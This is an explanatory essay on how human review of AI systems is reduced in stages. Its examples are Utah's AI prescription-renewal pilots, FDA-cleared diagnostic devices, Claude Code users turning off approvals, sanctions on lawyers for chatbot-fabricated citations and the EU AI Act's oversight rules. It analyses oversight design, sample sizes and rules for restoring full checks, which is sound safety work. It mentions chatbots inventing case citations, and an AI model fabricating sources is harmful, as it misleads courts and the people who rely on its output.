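Utah has put staged reduction into practice with patients. Since January 2026, an AI system made by Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for 192 common drugs. It can't prescribe anything new, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases.

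1. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal decision before the prescription goes to a pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The second phase provides as much information as the first but protects patients less, because a patient may already have taken the drug by the time a physician disagrees. It is a reasonable intermediate step if most mistakes can be corrected within days.

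The agreement defines the first two phases by patient numbers alone. It lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score the AI has to reach. Its review schedule does not provide for returning to an earlier phase after errors or updates, although the company plans to update its clinical guidelines and safety settings regularly. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

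State officials describe the phases differently. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they write that the AI must show consistent safety in Phase One before Phase Two begins. Neither document sets a pass mark, so in the state's account moving on depends on how the state judges the AI's performance.

Utah also has an agreement with Legion, a company testing an AI that renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 decisions, which allows four disagreements, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows nine. An AI that only just passed could still have a true disagreement rate as high as about 3.6% after the first stage and 1.6% after the second, at 95% confidence.

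Doctronic's 250 patients are not many for a list that includes both blood thinners and vitamin supplements. They come to little more than one patient per drug, and even if physicians had found no errors, the error rate could be as high as 1.2%. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the first stage as 250 requests in each group of medicines. The agreement's list has nine groups, so that would mean 2,250 reviews and a much stronger test, but the agreement gives the number only in patients.

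### The first results

In May, the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, and reviewers considered 31% of these referrals too cautious.

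The 97% figure is generous because a second physician saw only the renewals that the first had not approved, so a second opinion could only raise the score. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

Both 91% and 97% would fail Legion's test, though that may reflect the test as much as the AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, a physician in the AI's place would probably also have scored about 91%, and a 98% pass mark would exclude competent people. A better test would count only disagreements that could hurt a patient. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents,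 and Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement as minor-to-moderate at most.

Later figures are less reassuring. Nonalgorithmic cites data for January to September that journalists obtained from the state. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there were safety concerns. If the reviewed renewals were the ones the AI completed, those 13 were at least 2.2% of the total.

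Agreement between physicians and the AI also doesn't rule out errors, because both may lack the same information. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. Nonalgorithmic cites an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* noting that public documents don't show that the system has access to a patient's laboratory results.

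### The medical board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the programme only after it started, and argued that each renewal requires a clinician to recheck the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The American College of Physicians makes a similar argument, and adds that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

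The state refused the next day. Officials replied that the pilot was already operating at the normal standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every decision. This is a good reason not to suspend Phase One, but it doesn't answer the board's main worry, which was about the later renewals that no physician reviews.

Doctronic gives a better answer in its proposal to the state, where it claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If that is right, the AI should be compared with a clinician who signs in a hurry, and an AI that asks every patient about side effects might be an improvement. But nobody has yet compared the two. The state said in its early update that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

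The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but according to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in Phase One about seven months after its launch. The request count doesn't show whether the AI had passed 250 patients by then, because many people came back for a second or third prescription.

Phase Three may be the weakest part of the design because its monthly samples would be small. Patients made about 257 requests a month through September. If the AI processed that many renewals, a 5–10% sample would be 13 to 26 a month. Even if physicians found no errors, they would need five to nine months to complete the 119 checks needed to rule out a 2.5% error rate. A minimum number of reviews each month would work better than a percentage until the service grows.

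### Shorter stages, and devices that skip them

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Finding no errors in 100 cases rules out only error rates above 3%, and finding none in 500 rules out those above 0.6%.

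Shorter stages are defensible here because the AI can choose only from a few topical treatments, so most mistakes would do no worse than irritate a patient's skin. When each error does less harm, the break-even error rate is higher, and it takes fewer checks to show that the AI's error rate is below it. However, unlike Doctronic's AI, which starts from another clinician's decision, this one has to diagnose the patient, and a missed diagnosis could do far more harm than the wrong cream.

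The state also seems to have learned from Doctronic's limits on liability. Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic's terms of service capped damages and required individual arbitration. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from limiting its liability for harm that its AI's outputs cause. Nolla therefore has more reason to keep checking those outputs than a company that can pass its losses on to patients.

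Regulators have approved some diagnostic devices to work without a clinician from the first day, based on a trial. The best known is IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, and a clinic can act on its result without an eye specialist reading the images. The trial enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The makers had to show that the device detects more than 85% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and clears more than 82.5% of those without it (its specificity). It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%.

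A device that misses one case in eight would fail Legion's test badly. Regulators could still accept it because many people with diabetes never get the recommended eye examination, the disease usually progresses slowly, and a missed case can be caught if the patient returns the next year. The trial compared the device with an independent reading centre that used better images, so it measured accuracy more directly than Utah's agreement rates do. However, a trial cannot measure drift after the device goes on sale.

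ChestLink, an AI allowed on the European market since 2022, combines the two approaches. It writes final reports on chest X-rays only when it is highly confident that they are normal, and leaves the rest to radiologists. Its maker, Oxipit, has each hospital run it on old images and then under supervision before it reports alone.

The FDA lets makers of AI devices submit a plan for future updates. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and the results an update must achieve. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new application, but other significant changes do. An office could ask its AI vendor for a similar plan and decide in advance which updates would require a return to full review.

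### How users reduce review on their own

Most people who use AI have no set phases or pass marks for reducing review. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how users of its coding agent, Claude Code, change their habits with experience. New users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used the agent for around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

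The two trends fit together, because users who have switched approval off can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, since people who approve a long series of harmless commands tend to stop reading them.

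The data can't show whether the change was justified. An interruption rate of 9% doesn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes people catch, and many interruptions may simply add an instruction. People who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to reach 750 sessions, which would explain part of the rise.

Informal practice also lacks the second half of Dodge's plan, a rule for restoring full checks. A developer may switch off approval after 50 good sessions and have no rule for switching it back on, though the company may since have replaced the model used in those sessions. The developer could, for example, require approval for every action for a week after any model update or unwanted deletion.

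### Rules that require a check

In some work, people aren't allowed to reduce review, however good the AI system's record is. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. Judges have applied this rule, and similar state rules, to filings that cited cases invented by chatbots.

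The penalties have become heavier. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama found that fines weren't deterring lawyers, and removed three from a case over invented citations in two motions. One of them had used ChatGPT to add the citations, and the judge also held colleagues responsible for putting their names to the motions without checking. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of the 23 case quotations were fabricated. The court held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, whatever its source.

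That amounts to full review at any error rate. Full review would still be useful once AI systems almost never invent a case, because a real case may not support the argument, and a lawyer who hasn't read it can't answer a judge's questions about it. The harm from an invented case also falls largely on the court and the other side, and a lawyer's own break-even calculation would leave that out.

The duty is looser for work that doesn't go to court. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, which matches the office's situation almost exactly, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all, provided the lawyer has checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. The opinion doesn't specify how large that set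 should be, so a lawyer might stop after 20 clean checks, which prove very little about the tool's accuracy on the rest.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The EU has postponed the date Article 14 applies from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The listed uses include hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary contract summaries.

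For most high-risk systems, Article 14 sets no minimum share of outputs that a person must check, so spot-checking could satisfy it where the risks are modest. For systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, it requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. The second person adds much less protection if both start from the system's answer and tend to accept it.
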